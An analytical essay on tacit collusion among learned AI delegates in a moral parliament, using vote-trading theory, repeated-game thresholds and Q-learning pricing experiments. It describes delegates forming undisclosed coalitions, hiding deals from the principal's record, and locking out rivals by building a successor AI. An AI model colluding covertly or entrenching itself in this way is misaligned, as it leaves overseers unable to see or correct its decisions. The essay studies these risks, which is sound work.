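# Tacit collusion among learned agents acting as delegates in a moral parliament

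## What a moral parliament is, and what would count as collusion in it

A moral parliament is a procedure for deciding what to do when you don't know which moral theory is correct. Delegates represent every theory the decision-maker finds at all plausible. They bargain and vote in an imaginary chamber, and the decision-maker does what they decide. Philosophers devised the procedure for one person's private deliberation. In 2022 and 2023, several AI researchers proposed running it inside AI systems, with a trained model or a prompted language model acting as each delegate. Such learned delegates might come to favour one another in ways that nobody taught them and no transcript shows, much as pricing algorithms in simulations have learned to keep prices high without communicating. This would not obviously be a fault, because delegates in a moral parliament are supposed to make deals with one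 another.

### Moral uncertainty and the allotment of seats

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what is right or wrong, just as a person can be uncertain whether it will rain. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives the example of someone who is unsure what to have for dinner because they are unsure whether eating meat is wrong. The probability a person gives to a moral theory is their credence in it, and the problem is how to choose what to do given their credences in different theories.

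The obvious methods all have known defects. One could follow the theory with the highest credence, but then the answer depends on how one counts theories. Someone who is 10% sure of egoism and 90% sure of utilitarianism, with that 90% spread evenly over ten versions, would have to follow egoism, because each version of utilitarianism gets only 9%. One could choose the option most likely to be permissible, but that ignores how much is at stake according to each theory. Or one could score every option by every theory and take the average, weighted by credence. That method responds to stakes, but it needs a common scale for an absolute prohibition and a sum of welfare, and there is no agreed one. It also means that a theory with a minute credence and enormous stakes can determine the result.

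Nick Bostrom's blog post *Moral Uncertainty: Towards a Solution?* (2009) proposed the parliament as a way around these problems, in a version Bostrom was developing with Toby Ord. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain for support on various issues before they vote. Bostrom's example gives 10% to total utilitarianism and 90% to egoism. The parliament mostly serves the person's own satisfaction but makes concessions on the issues most important to utilitarianism, so the person might give part of their income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly. The theories don't need a common scale, because each has a fixed number of votes. Its delegates can choose where to use those votes, but they can't get more by declaring every question momentous.

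Bostrom called the model an under-determined metaphor. Newberry and Ord added more detail twelve years later. In their simplest version, a moral theory gets one seat in a hundred-seat chamber for each percentage point of credence in it. Delegates negotiate before each vote, and may propose new options, agree on a compromise, or trade votes on one motion for votes on another.

### Proportional chances voting

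Giving each theory seats in proportion to its credence does not guarantee it proportional influence. Under plurality voting, where the option with the most votes wins, delegates for a theory with 51 of the hundred seats can win every motion without talking to the other delegates. Heitzig and Simmons (2020), in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, make the same criticism of real assemblies, where even a faction with 49% of the seats may be unable to influence any decision.

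Newberry and Ord therefore favour proportional chances voting. Each delegate casts one vote on each motion, and an option that receives v of the N votes wins with probability v/N. If a theory assigns the value u(x) to each option x, persuading one delegate to switch from x to y is worth (u(y) − u(x))/N to that theory, however the other delegates vote. Under plurality voting, the same switch is worth nothing unless the vote is close. So under proportional chances voting, other delegations, including large ones, always have a reason to seek a small delegation's votes.

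The rule rewards compromise. Suppose one theory has 60 seats and another has 40. Each values its own favourite option at 1, the other's favourite at 0, and a third, compromise option at 0.8. If both vote for their favourites, the lottery gives them expected values of 0.6 and 0.4. If all hundred delegates vote for the compromise, both get 0.8. Under plurality, the larger theory would get 1 by voting for its favourite, so it would have no reason to bargain.

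Once the smaller theory has committed its 40 votes to the compromise, the larger one does even better by returning to its favourite, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92. The smaller theory has the same incentive, and if both act on it they are back at 0.6 and 0.4. Heitzig and Simmons find this weakness in existing lottery methods, because strategic voters ignore the compromise and vote for their favourites. They propose a ballot that lets voters approve a compromise only if enough others do too. *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino, 2025) is the journal version of this idea. Newberry and Ord write as though delegates keep their bargains. One can assume this of imaginary delegates, but real ones need a reason to keep a promise, such as an enforced contract or the prospect of meeting again.

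### Kira's Dinner

In Newberry and Ord's running example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Her own welfare would be highest with the pie, then the linguine, then the curry. She divides her credence among four views. Human Welfare counts only the welfare of people. Vertebrate Welfare also counts pigs but gives clams negligible weight, and Animal Welfare counts clams too. No Pork flatly prohibits eating pork.

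| Theory | Seats | Pork pie | Linguine with clams | Lentil curry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare | 40 | permissible | impermissible | impermissible |
| Vertebrate Welfare | 30 | impermissible | permissible | impermissible |
| Animal Welfare | 10 | impermissible | impermissible | permissible |
| No Pork | 20 | impermissible | permissible | permissible |

Following the most probable theory gives Kira the pork pie. Choosing the option most likely to be permissible gives her the linguine, which has a 50% chance. If the parliament votes without bargaining, No Pork has no preference between the linguine and the lentil curry, so assume its 20 votes go to the curry. The lottery then gives the pork a 40% chance and the other two dishes 30% each. Three delegations face a 40% chance of a meal they find abhorrent, and Animal Welfare, which also objects to the clams in the linguine, faces a 70%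 chance. Human Welfare would lose little more than the pleasure of a single dinner by conceding, while the others would gain a good deal, and no delegation strongly objects to the curry. Newberry and Ord conclude that the parliament would most plausibly recommend the curry.

They grant that the example has too little structure for a formal verdict, and it does seem to leave out why Human Welfare's 40 delegates would vote for lentils. Lentils are their last choice, so they have no reason to do so on this motion alone. The good outcome therefore depends on vote trading, in which these delegates get something in return, most naturally support on another motion where human welfare has more at stake.

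Newberry and Ord deliberately allow vote trading because, without it, delegates who decide narrow questions one at a time cannot concede one that is trivial by their theory's standards in return for a later one that is grave. The parliament can then make a series of decisions that every theory ranks below some other series. Combining all of life's choices into one motion would fix this, but nobody could work out the result. A coalition is therefore not in itself a fault in a moral parliament. In Kira's case, the ballots alone would show 40 delegates voting for the dish their theory ranks last, even though the procedure was working as intended.

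### From imaginary delegates to learned ones

A drawback of proportional chances voting is that the lottery will occasionally pick an option that almost nobody voted for. Newberry and Ord avoid this with a method from Bostrom's earlier post. The delegates must believe that a lottery will decide, and they negotiate and vote accordingly, but the option with the most votes wins. Newberry and Ord remark that in a real parliament the deception would be obvious, "at least over time", but that a thought experiment can assume the delegates don't know.

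The trick can misfire even when the delegates are completely unaware of it. Suppose the talks in Kira's parliament break down with the delegates split 40, 30 and 30. Under a true lottery, the pork pie has a 40% chance however its opponents divide their votes, so they have no reason to unite just to stop it. But under plurality rule, the same ballots give the pork pie an outright win, even though 60 delegates strongly object to it.

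Learned delegates may not stay ignorant of the true voting rule. If motions regularly split 60 to 40 and the lottery were real, the larger side would win ten in a row only about 0.6% of the time, so a delegate with a memory could notice that the lottery is not real. Even if no delegate notices, training that rewards delegates for what the parliament actually does will favour whatever way of voting earns the most reward under the true rule. That rule is plurality, which gives complete control to a bloc of 51 and so rewards forming one. Newberry and Ord do not discuss trained delegates, so this is an inference from how reinforcement learning works. A designer might keep delegates voting as if the lottery were real by computing rewards from vote shares instead of outcomes.

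Other stipulations are just as fragile. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a 2014 discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes Bostrom as wanting to rule out blackmail among the delegates, though without fully specifying what that would exclude. One participant argued that rational delegates would overstate their preferences to get better terms. Another replied that, since the setting is an idealised hypothetical, one could stipulate that delegates show their true preferences. A third, answering Eliezer Yudkowsky's worry about threats, suspected a more general problem, that delegates with real intelligence might do all sorts of things nobody foresaw, and suggested giving them a fixed algorithm for accepting deals. The AI proposals have mostly relied on intelligent delegates instead.

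In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika list an automated moral parliament among the goals for machine ethics research. Sub-agents would submit decisions to an internal parliament that draws on the ethical beliefs of several stakeholders. Hendrycks and Mazeika expect this parliament to be harder to game than a single objective, because it has many overlapping parts, and perhaps quicker than a human at restraining a rogue agent. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks describes an AI that simulates a parliament with 40% utilitarian, 30% Kantian and 30% virtue-ethical delegates and follows the outcome. The utilitarians might want to replace humanity with something happier. The Kantians forbid this but do not much care how well people live, so the two groups agree to keep humans and maximise their wellbeing. *An Overview of Catastrophic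 AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, suggests that AIs could emulate a parliament of stakeholders to make decisions in real time. In *Automated Parliaments* (2023), Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler partially implemented a parliament with language models, and they keep the assumption that the delegates believe in the lottery.

The argument from many overlapping parts assumes that the parts do not fail together. If the delegates have learned to back one another, gaming one of them may be enough to game several, and if the parliament acts faster than people can follow, nobody will be able to notice. Elsewhere in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks predicts that reciprocity could emerge within a community of AIs and that AIs may be nepotistic towards one another. His concern there is that humans will be left out, and he does not consider in the passage on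 moral parliaments whether some delegates might be left out too.

### Four ways of voting together

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) notes that collusion has no universal definition but generally refers to secretive cooperation between some parties at the expense of others. Collusion is explicit if the parties communicate and tacit if they do not. In a market, cooperation among sellers is itself harmful because buyers rely on them to compete. A moral parliament relies on its delegates to cooperate, so collusion there has to mean something narrower than cooperation.

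A delegate's sincere vote on a motion is the one it would cast if it considered only its own theory's ranking of the options. Suppose Kira's parliament sits every day. On Monday it chooses between pork pie and lentils, and on Tuesday between spending her spare money on a holiday and giving it to an animal shelter. Human Welfare's sincere votes are for the pie and the holiday, and Vertebrate Welfare's are for the lentils and the shelter. But Human Welfare votes for the lentils on Monday, and Vertebrate Welfare votes for the holiday on Tuesday.

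This may be an open deal. The two delegations settled the terms during the negotiation period, the terms were recorded, and any other delegation could have offered better ones. Newberry and Ord have this case in mind, as does Hendrycks.

It may be an explicit secret deal, in which the delegations agreed to those same terms through a channel that the record leaves out, or in phrases that only they understand.

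It may also be a tacit vote exchange. Over many sittings, and without communicating, each delegation has come to support motions from the other that it would sincerely vote against, and would perhaps stop if the other stopped. Such an exchange need not hurt anyone else, but it becomes tacit collusion when it benefits the pair at others' expense.

Similar theories can agree without colluding. If Kira could pay for a neighbour's medical treatment without harming any animal, Human Welfare and Vertebrate Welfare would both sincerely vote for it, and for every similar motion, without either giving anything up. Newberry and Ord count it as an advantage of the parliament that ten varieties of utilitarianism with nine delegates each can vote exactly like one utilitarian party of ninety. A high correlation between two delegates' votes is therefore poor evidence of a coalition. Votes that a delegate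 casts against its own theory's ranking are better evidence, though even these may only be one side of an open bargain.

Hammond and colleagues observe that the division between explicit and tacit collusion may break down for agents whose communication looks nothing like human communication, and that simple systems may have no intention to collude. They add that two agents' decisions can become correlated through a common cause as well as through messages. Two delegates built on the same language model share a large common cause. If their shared training pulls both towards, say, cautious options, at least one may be representing its theory badly, but neither is favouring the other. The term "undisclosed coalition" is best kept for delegates who favour one another in a lasting way that is not declared in the parliament's record, whether through tacit exchange or hidden messages, and whether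 or not they intend to collude.

### What is wrong with an undisclosed coalition

Even if open coalitions are welcome, the first objection to undisclosed ones is that influence no longer follows credence. Suppose three theories hold 45, 30 and 25 seats, and the two smaller ones always back each other. Under plurality voting, those two win every motion, and the theory that the principal (the person, group or AI system on whose behalf the parliament decides) thinks most probable gets nothing. *Voting Blocs, Coalitions and Parties* (Eguia 2006) models a voting bloc as a single player whose coordination changes the outcome, and shows that members of an assembly can have a strategic incentive to form one. Proportional chances voting weakens the effect, because the pair can never have more than a 55% chance of winning a motion. But on the motions that matter most to one partner, that is still much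 more than the 30% or 25% its own seats would give it.

An open coalition could win the same votes by combining its seats, but the theory with 45 seats would know about it and could make either partner a better offer. Newberry and Ord's case for the parliament relies on such counteroffers, since they expect every party to have a reason to bargain even with small minorities. A delegation cannot outbid terms it has not seen, and if the exchange is tacit, it may not know that one exists.

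Hidden collusion can also mislead the principal. Suppose Kira reads Monday's record and finds that Human Welfare voted for lentils with no deal on file. She may well infer that lentils are good for her. She may also reconsider her ethics, move ten points of credence from one theory to another, and expect the parliament's recommendations to change by ten seats' worth. If a hidden coalition spans both theories, the change could be far smaller, and she couldn't learn why from the record.

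Requiring delegates to declare every deal would leave two problems. First, a majority could still exclude the minority openly. One participant in the 2014 LessWrong discussion described an AI that gets its values from a parliament of this sort and is about to build its successor. A majority of the theories could vote openly for a successor that represents only them. Participants in two workshops had looked for a voting rule that reliably prevents this and had not found one. Second, delegates can cooperate without making a deal. The rule would forbid a secret bargain between Human Welfare and Vertebrate Welfare, but if the two had only fallen into the habit of supporting each other, they would have no deal to declare. Competition law may have a similar gap. The OECD's *Algorithmic Competition* (2023), a background note for competition authorities, finds that existing law already covers algorithms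 that help people carry out an agreement, but may miss algorithms that arrive at high prices by themselves, because the law depends on finding an agreement or communication between rivals.

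## When exchanging votes without an agreement pays

A delegate that votes against its own theory's ranking gives something up, and without an agreement it has no assurance of getting anything in return. Economists have studied the same problem among firms that would all profit from high prices but can't legally agree to charge them. Their answer is that firms that compete repeatedly may each avoid undercutting the others today because they expect to lose more later if they do. The same reasoning applies to votes with little change, except that two cooperating delegates in a chamber of three can do things that two firms in a market of three can't.

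### The condition for a lasting exchange

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, starts with two firms that sell the same product at the same cost. If both keep the price high, they split the collusive profit. Either could undercut the other slightly and take the whole profit for one period, but the other would see this and drop its price to cost, and neither would earn anything from then on. The firms need not communicate at any point.

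Let r be an agent's payoff per round under joint restraint, d its payoff in the round when it defects, and p its payoff in every round after that, as punishment. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. Restraint is worth r + δr + δ²r + …, which adds up to r/(1 − δ). Defecting is worth d + δp/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when

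δ ≥ (d − r)/(d − p).

For the two firms, r is half the collusive profit, d is all of it and p is zero, so the threshold is 1/2.

Suppose a parliament has three delegates, A, B and C, with one vote each. In every session, each delegate champions one bill, and they vote on all three bills at once. A bill needs two votes to pass. If it passes, its champion gains 3 and the other delegates lose 2 each. If it fails, nothing changes.

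If everyone votes sincerely, every bill fails by two votes to one and everyone gets 0. If A and B vote for each other's bills, both bills pass. A and B get 3 − 2 = 1 each, while C loses 2 on each bill and gets −4. If B votes for A's bill but A votes against B's, A gets 3 in that session. If B then votes sincerely in every later session, A gets 0 in each of them. The exchange therefore holds if the discount factor is at least (3 − 1)/(3 − 0) = 2/3.

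That figure is not hard to reach. A delegate that cares about later sessions as much as this one, but thinks each session has a one in three chance of being the last, has a discount factor of 2/3, even though such a parliament would sit for only three sessions on average. But a learned delegate whose training rewards it only for the current motion has a discount factor of zero, so the exchange gives it no reason to give up its own preference on that motion.

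In general, if a passed bill gives its champion a gain of g and every other delegate a loss of c, the threshold is c/g. Delegate A only has to compare its loss from B's bill with its gain from its own bill, both measured by A's moral theory, so the condition doesn't need the common scale that rival theories lack.

Ivaldi and colleagues add that collusion is harder when firms meet rarely, because punishment comes later. Their example is the US government's bulk buying of vaccines, which makes each auction larger and the next one more distant. If A and B have bills to exchange only once in ten sessions, their discount factor per session must be at least the tenth root of 2/3, or about 0.96. If everyone knows which session is the last, no one can be punished for defecting in it. Delegates who reason this through will vote sincerely in that session, which removes the punishment for defecting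 in the session before, and so on back to the first.

The order of voting matters too. If the chamber votes on A's bill before B's, B gains nothing by defecting, since A can retaliate within the session. Only A is tempted to defect, because it already has what it wanted when B's bill comes up. A participant in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* thought that trading would more or less collapse if delegates voted in sequence and had no enforceable contracts. That is right for a single session, but repeated sessions can take the place of enforceable contracts.

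The comparison with firms doesn't hold for the outsider. If two of three firms raise their prices, the third can undercut them and take their customers. C can't disrupt A and B's exchange by voting against their bills, because A and B already have the two votes they need.

### The paradox of vote trading

If A and B can exchange votes, so can A and C, and B and C. When all three pairs do so, all three bills pass and each delegate gets 3 − 2 − 2 = −1. Each exchange looked beneficial to the two delegates who made it, yet all three are worse off than if everyone had voted sincerely.

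Riker and Brams (1973) named this result in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*. *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020) reproduces their example with three voters and six bills. Without trading, every bill passes and each voter gets 2. Two voters then trade votes to defeat two of the bills, which raises their payoffs to 4 each and lowers the third voter's to −4. Once the other two pairs have traded in the same way, all six bills fail and everyone gets 0. Riker and Brams concluded that occasional trading probably benefits society but that systematic trading may not. Uslaner and Davis (1975), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, found the same paradox even under a unanimity rule.

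In the three-delegate parliament, a delegate who notices the problem cannot escape it by stopping alone. If A starts voting against the other two bills, B and C still provide two votes for each, so both pass. If B and C respond by voting against A's bill, A falls from −1 to −4. All three would have to stop together. In Riker and Brams's example, too, no pair can improve on the final position, though the three voters together could trade back to where they began. *Reciprocity and Resistance to Comprehensive Reform* (Fischbacher and Schudy, 2010) describes early experiments by McKelvey and Ordeshook in which committees could talk face to face and, in some versions, cancel trades by common consent. Some committees cancelled every trade. Delegates who had begun exchanging votes without communicating would find it harder to arrange a joint cancellation.

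Whoever sets the agenda can produce the same bad result without any exchange of votes. Casella and Macé describe a construction by Câmara and Eguia that uses the payoffs of 3 and −2. The agenda setter cuts each bill in half and puts half of A's bill and half of B's into one package. The package is worth (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5 to A and to B, so both sincerely vote for it. A second package does the same for A and C, and a third for B and C. All three packages pass, so every bill becomes law and everyone gets −1, even though every vote was sincere. This is a gap in Bostrom's sketch of the moral parliament, which doesn't specify who sets the agenda.

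Now assume that a passed bill causes each of the other delegates a loss of 1 instead of 2. If only A and B exchange votes, they get 2 each and C gets −2, and the threshold falls to 1/3. If all three pairs exchange votes, everyone gets 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, more than the 0 they get from sincere voting. Casella and Macé show that when N voters each champion one bill, passing every bill benefits everyone if each champion's gain from their own bill is more than N − 1 times the loss it causes each other voter. With three delegates and a gain of 3, the loss must be below 1.5.

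The votes would look the same in both parliaments. All three delegates would regularly support bills that their theories oppose, and would get support in return. With a loss of 2 they would be harming one another, but with a loss of 1 they would be doing what Newberry and Ord hoped delegates would do. To tell whether an exchange is harmful, an auditor would therefore also need to know what the bills are worth to each theory and who is left out.

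In theory, exchanges need not stay within a narrow majority either. Volden and Carrubba (2000), in *Coalitional Politics and Logrolling in Legislative Institutions*, model a legislature that chooses its own voting rule with later vote trading in mind. Depending on conditions, coalitions range from the smallest that can win to the whole chamber. As in the three-delegate example, members stay in the coalition because they expect that if they vote down others' bills, their own will be voted down later.

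### The same exchange under a lottery

If the parliament actually uses proportional chances voting, then under sincere voting each bill gets one of the three votes and passes a third of the time. Each delegate's expected payoff is (3 − 2 − 2)/3 = −1/3, which is negative because the lottery sometimes passes bills that two of the three delegates oppose.

If A and B exchange votes, their bills each pass with probability 2/3 and C's with probability 1/3. The table gives the payoffs of A, B and C, in that order, with the cost again set to 2.

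| How they vote | Majority rule | Lottery (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| All sincerely | 0, 0, 0 | −1/3, −1/3, −1/3 |
| A and B exchange votes | 1, 1, −4 | 0, 0, −5/3 |
| B supports A, but A defects | 3, −2, −2 | 2/3, −1, −1 |
| All three pairs exchange votes | −1, −1, −1 | −1, −1, −1 |

Relative to sincere voting, A gains 1/3 from the exchange under the lottery and C loses 4/3. Under majority rule, A gained 1 and C lost 4. One vote used to decide a bill but now shifts its chance of passing by only 1/3, so the reward for cooperating, the temptation to defect and the punishment all shrink by the same factor. The threshold therefore stays at (2/3 − 0)/(2/3 + 1/3) = 2/3, which means an exchange is no harder to sustain even though delegates gain less from it.

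The lottery also creates more opportunities to trade votes. Riker and Brams saw that under majority rule, a trade benefits both sides only if each receives a vote that changes a result. Under the lottery, every vote is worth having. One participant in the 2014 discussion drew the extreme conclusion that each delegate would trade away its votes on everything except the issue it cared about most.

### What outcomes reveal about votes

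Delegates can only punish a defection they can detect. Suppose the parliament keeps individual votes secret from them and announces only which bills passed. Under majority rule, this secrecy makes little difference. A knows that it voted for its own bill and that C votes against it, so if the bill fails, B must have defected.

Under the lottery, A's bill fails with probability 1/3 if B supported it and 2/3 if B didn't. Each failure therefore doubles the odds that B has defected, and each success halves them. If B has stopped supporting A's bills, A will need about fifteen sessions on average to see five more failures than successes, which multiplies the odds of defection by 32.

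Firms that can't see their rivals' prices have a similar problem. In a model that Ivaldi and colleagues take from Green and Porter, a firm that sells nothing in some period can't tell whether a rival undercut it or demand vanished. If the firms ignored such periods, each could cheat and blame low demand. So they start a price war after every such period, long enough to deter cheating and no longer, even though sometimes no firm has cheated. If demand vanishes more than half the time, collusion fails however patient the firms are.

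In the three-delegate parliament, the secret lottery is already too noisy for the corresponding scheme to work. Suppose A and B suspend their exchange for a while whenever a partner's bill fails. Voting for A's bill reduces B's expected payoff by 2/3, so B gains 2/3 by defecting. Defecting raises the chance that A's bill fails by 1/3, so the threat of suspension deters B only if B would lose at least 2 from it. But A's bill fails in one session in three even when B votes for it. B would therefore lose an average of at least 2/3 per session to suspensions it didn't cause, while gaining only 1/3 from the exchange, so the scheme fails at any discount factor. Very patient partners might do better by penalising only the suspected defector, who would keep supporting the other's bills for a few sessions without getting support in return. Much of what one partner lost would then go to the other.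 However, the two delegates would have to find this more complicated arrangement without discussing it.

None of this applies if the parliament publishes individual votes. A principal can use that record to check the delegates, but it also shows A at once what B did, so the threshold is 2/3 again.

Fischbacher and Schudy's experiment with 219 people measured how much this visibility matters. Groups of three voted in turn on three bills, each worth 6 points to one member and −2 to each of the others. Members could not talk or make binding promises, and the groups were reshuffled at random in each of twelve rounds so that nobody could build a reputation with a partner. Purely selfish players would have passed nothing, yet 67% of those who stood to lose from the first bill voted for it when votes were open, compared with 35% when votes were secret. Open voting worked mostly by encouraging people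 to expect support in return. With open votes, 75% supported at least one bill that would lose them points before their own came up, compared with 41% with secret votes. Among those whose own bill had passed, the share who then supported a later one was only slightly higher with open votes, at 30% compared with 24%.

In other sessions the groups could first adopt all three bills as a package, by unanimous vote, for a gain of 2 points each. With open voting, members whose bill came first on the alternative agenda learned to veto the package, doing so about 20% of the time in the early rounds and about 70% in the late ones. They expected to do better by exchanging votes with one other member at the third's expense, and on average they did. A moral parliament could lose an open compromise in the same way if some delegates had learned to expect more from exchanging votes with only some of the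 others. The subjects were human, though, and the experiment doesn't show that learned delegates would be as willing to trust and repay strangers.

### Blocs of unequal size

Real credences are rarely equal. Suppose three theories have credences of 40%, 35% and 25%, and each delegation votes as a bloc. Any two blocs form a majority, with 75, 65 or 60 of the 100 seats, so under majority rule the chamber works the same way as the three-delegate parliament. The 25-seat bloc is as useful a partner as the 40-seat one, and any pair that lasts leaves the third bloc with no influence, even if the third bloc's theory had a credence of 49%.

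Under the lottery, whether a bloc benefits from an exchange again depends on the blocs' sizes. With the same payoffs of 3 and −2, suppose the 40-seat and 25-seat blocs support each other's bills. The larger bloc raises the chance of its partner's bill by 40 points, which lowers its own expected payoff by 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. In return, the chance of its own bill rises by 25 points, which is worth 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. It loses more than it gains, so it would refuse at any discount factor. The 35-seat bloc gains slightly from an exchange with the 25-seat bloc, since it loses 0.7 and gains 0.75, but it needs a discount factor of at least 0.93. When the 40-seat and 35-seat blocs exchange votes, the larger bloc needs a discount factor of at least 0.76.

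A larger bloc could avoid this by lending only as many votes as it receives, which brings the threshold back to 2/3. Delegations that bargain openly can easily agree to trade 25 votes for 25. Delegations that can't talk would each have to work out from the other's behaviour how many votes to lend, which is harder than falling into a habit of voting together.

### Threats and entrenchment

A defector can face something worse than a return to sincere voting. If B defects, A can start exchanging votes with C instead. A still gets 1 per session, so it loses nothing by switching, while B replaces C as the outsider and gets −4. The threshold then falls from 2/3 to (3 − 1)/(3 + 4), or 2/7. Even delegates who care little about the future could keep up an exchange if each knew that its partner could replace it. This fits the finding of *Legislative cooperation among impatient legislators* (2006) that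 cooperation can last among impatient legislators in many settings.

The 2014 discussion shows how hard it would be to apply Bostrom's ban on blackmail. One concern was that a delegate could win concessions by threatening to vote against something others thought vital. A participant replied that others would be desperate to trade for such votes unless the voting rule assured them that a lone holdout couldn't do much damage. Another suggested comparing bargains with what would happen if no one traded. By that standard, B has no complaint if A merely stops supporting B's bills, because B ends up where it would have been without the exchange. B can complain if A starts voting for C's bills instead, since that leaves B far worse off than if no one had traded. But any delegate may vote for C's bills, and A can do so without threatening B, so a ban on blackmail would not stop it.

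C could also use A and B's dependence on each other. If C votes for A's bill and asks for nothing in return, A no longer needs B and can get 3 per session by dropping its support for B's bill. C then gets −2 instead of −4. An outsider willing to accept a loss can therefore unsettle even a profitable exchange, though B may respond by offering a vote with nothing asked in return.

A coalition could protect itself against this by permanently removing the outsider, for instance by building a successor AI that leaves out the outsider's theory. Participants in the 2014 discussion called the problem of preventing such removals "ensemble stability", and one of them observed that removing a member is almost the same as forming a majority bloc irreversibly. Removal is worse than an ordinary exchange because it can't be undone. A and B's exchange lasts only as long as both expect it to, and C may regain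 its influence when one of them defects. Once C has no seat, it has no votes to tempt either partner away with. A and B might want to remove C even if they don't dislike its bills, because each also gains security against being replaced.

The same participant thought the lottery might help, since delegates that didn't yet know which lock-out motions would come up, or in what order, would want to agree never to support one. Some would still refuse if they thought they could lock out their opponents first. Two delegates that already exchange votes can roughly predict which side of such a motion they would be on, so they have less reason to make this agreement.

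A real lottery may make lock-outs more likely. Under majority rule, a bloc with 35% of the votes could never exclude the others by itself, but under the lottery its motion to do so has a 35% chance of passing and needs to pass only once. If the bloc can propose the motion again in every session, the chance that it passes within five sessions is 1 − 0.65⁵, or about 88%, unless a rival bloc excludes it first. The lottery protects minorities on ordinary motions because their wins and losses even out over many draws, but an irreversible motion leaves no later draws to make up for a loss. The workshop participants' fallback was a special rule for motions about successors, though they thought such motions would be hard to define without leaving a loophole.

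### What the model leaves out

The example assumes that every session offers the same stakes and that each delegate knows what the bills are worth to the others. If stakes vary, a delegate may cooperate on small bills and defect on a large one, because the immediate gain is unusually large while the later punishment is only average. Ivaldi and colleagues describe the same effect in markets, where firms are most tempted to undercut one another when demand peaks.

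It also assumes that a large enough gain on one bill can make up for any loss on another. No gain on its own bill can compensate a delegate whose theory absolutely forbids what another's bill would do. The threshold c/g is then above 1, so no discount factor is high enough. Exchanges should therefore be easier between theories that weigh gains against losses than between those with strict prohibitions, at least on the motions that the prohibitions cover.

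With only three members, any two traders form a majority. Miller warns in *Logrolling, Vote Trading, and the Paradox of Voting* that such examples hide the difference between a coalition large enough to win any vote and a few voters who can change the result only because the others are closely divided. In a hundred-seat chamber with many small delegations, two partners may be far short of a majority. Under majority rule, they could then gain only on close votes or by drawing in others, each of whom would have to learn to trade votes in the same way.

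The most important omission is how an exchange would begin. Voting sincerely in every session is also an equilibrium at every discount factor, because a delegate that supports another's bill only loses if nobody returns the support. Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that economic theory can identify the possible equilibria of a market but offers little guidance on which of them firms will reach, or how. The threshold of 2/3 marks where an exchange could survive, but whether learned delegates would ever reach one depends on how they learn.

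## What reinforcement learners do in pricing games

Economists have studied learners in repeated games mainly by letting pricing programs compete in simulated markets. The programs often end up charging high prices, although nobody told them to and they can't exchange messages. Economists disagree about why the prices stay high. Each program may have learned that its rival answers a price cut with a price war, so cutting is unprofitable. That would be the kind of bargain the discount-factor condition describes. Or neither program may ever have discovered that cutting would be profitable, in which case prices stay high without any threat of retaliation.

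### How Q-learning works

Most of these experiments use Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program repeats the actions that earned it most. The program keeps a table with a row for every state (what it can observe before it acts) and a column for every action. Each cell, Q(s, a), holds the program's estimate of what it will earn, with later rewards discounted, if it takes action a in state s and chooses well afterwards.

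In each round the program finds the row for the current state. It usually takes the action with the highest number in that row, but sometimes it explores by picking an action at random. It then receives a reward π, sees the next state s′, and revises the one cell it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × the highest Q in row s′].

The learning rate α determines how far a single experience moves the estimate, and δ is the discount factor.

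Suppose two sellers have both been charging a high price. One values charging it again at 6.75 and undercutting at 6.8, so it undercuts. It earns 0.37 in that round and reaches a state whose best action it values at only 6.0, because its rival has tended to charge low prices there. With a learning rate α = 0.15 and a discount factor δ = 0.95, its estimate for undercutting falls to 0.85 × 6.8 + 0.15 × (0.37 + 0.95 × 6.0), or about 6.69, which makes the high price look better. The seller's table of values can come to reflect a rival's punishment in this way, even though nothing in it explicitly represents a rival or a punishment.

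A single program in an unchanging environment will find the best action for every state if it explores enough. Two programs learning together have no such guarantee, because each keeps changing the environment the other is learning about. Researchers have to run the simulation to see whether the two programs settle into stable behavior, and what that behavior is.

### High prices without messages

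Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two Q-learning programs in a market where each sells one product that costs it 1 per unit to supply. Buyers choose one of the two products or buy neither. If the sellers competed only once, each would do best to charge about 1.47. Their joint profit is highest when both charge about 1.93, and each then earns roughly 50% more than when both charge 1.47.

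The programs choose from 15 equally spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97. They store only the two prices from the last round, so each table has 15 × 15 = 225 rows and 3,375 cells. They start with no information about the market. In round t a program picks a price at random with probability e^(−βt). In the main experiment β is 0.000004, so this probability is still about two thirds after 100,000 rounds and falls to about 2% after a million. A run ends when the highest-valued price in every row of both tables has stayed the same for 100,000 rounds.

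Calvano and colleagues measure the result by the profit gain, which is 0% at the competitive profit and 100% at the profit of a perfect cartel. It averaged 85% over 1,000 runs and stayed between 70% and 90% when they varied the learning rate and the amount of exploration. Both sellers settled on the same price in only a little more than a quarter of runs. In the others, they charged different prices or moved through a repeating cycle.

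The programs priced more or less competitively when theory predicts they should. Lowering the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35 cut the profit gain to 16%, and the coarse price grid alone could account for 12%. Programs that had no memory of past prices, and so could not punish anyone, also gained little.

Collusion also survived when the sellers had unequal costs. When one seller's costs were a quarter of the other's, the profit gain was still 71%, and the less efficient seller got a disproportionate share of it. Unequal agents can evidently settle on lopsided terms without communicating, which is relevant to delegations of unequal size. Collusion weakened more when another seller entered and left the market at random. The profit gain then fell below 60%, and undercutting became profitable in a sizable fraction of cases.

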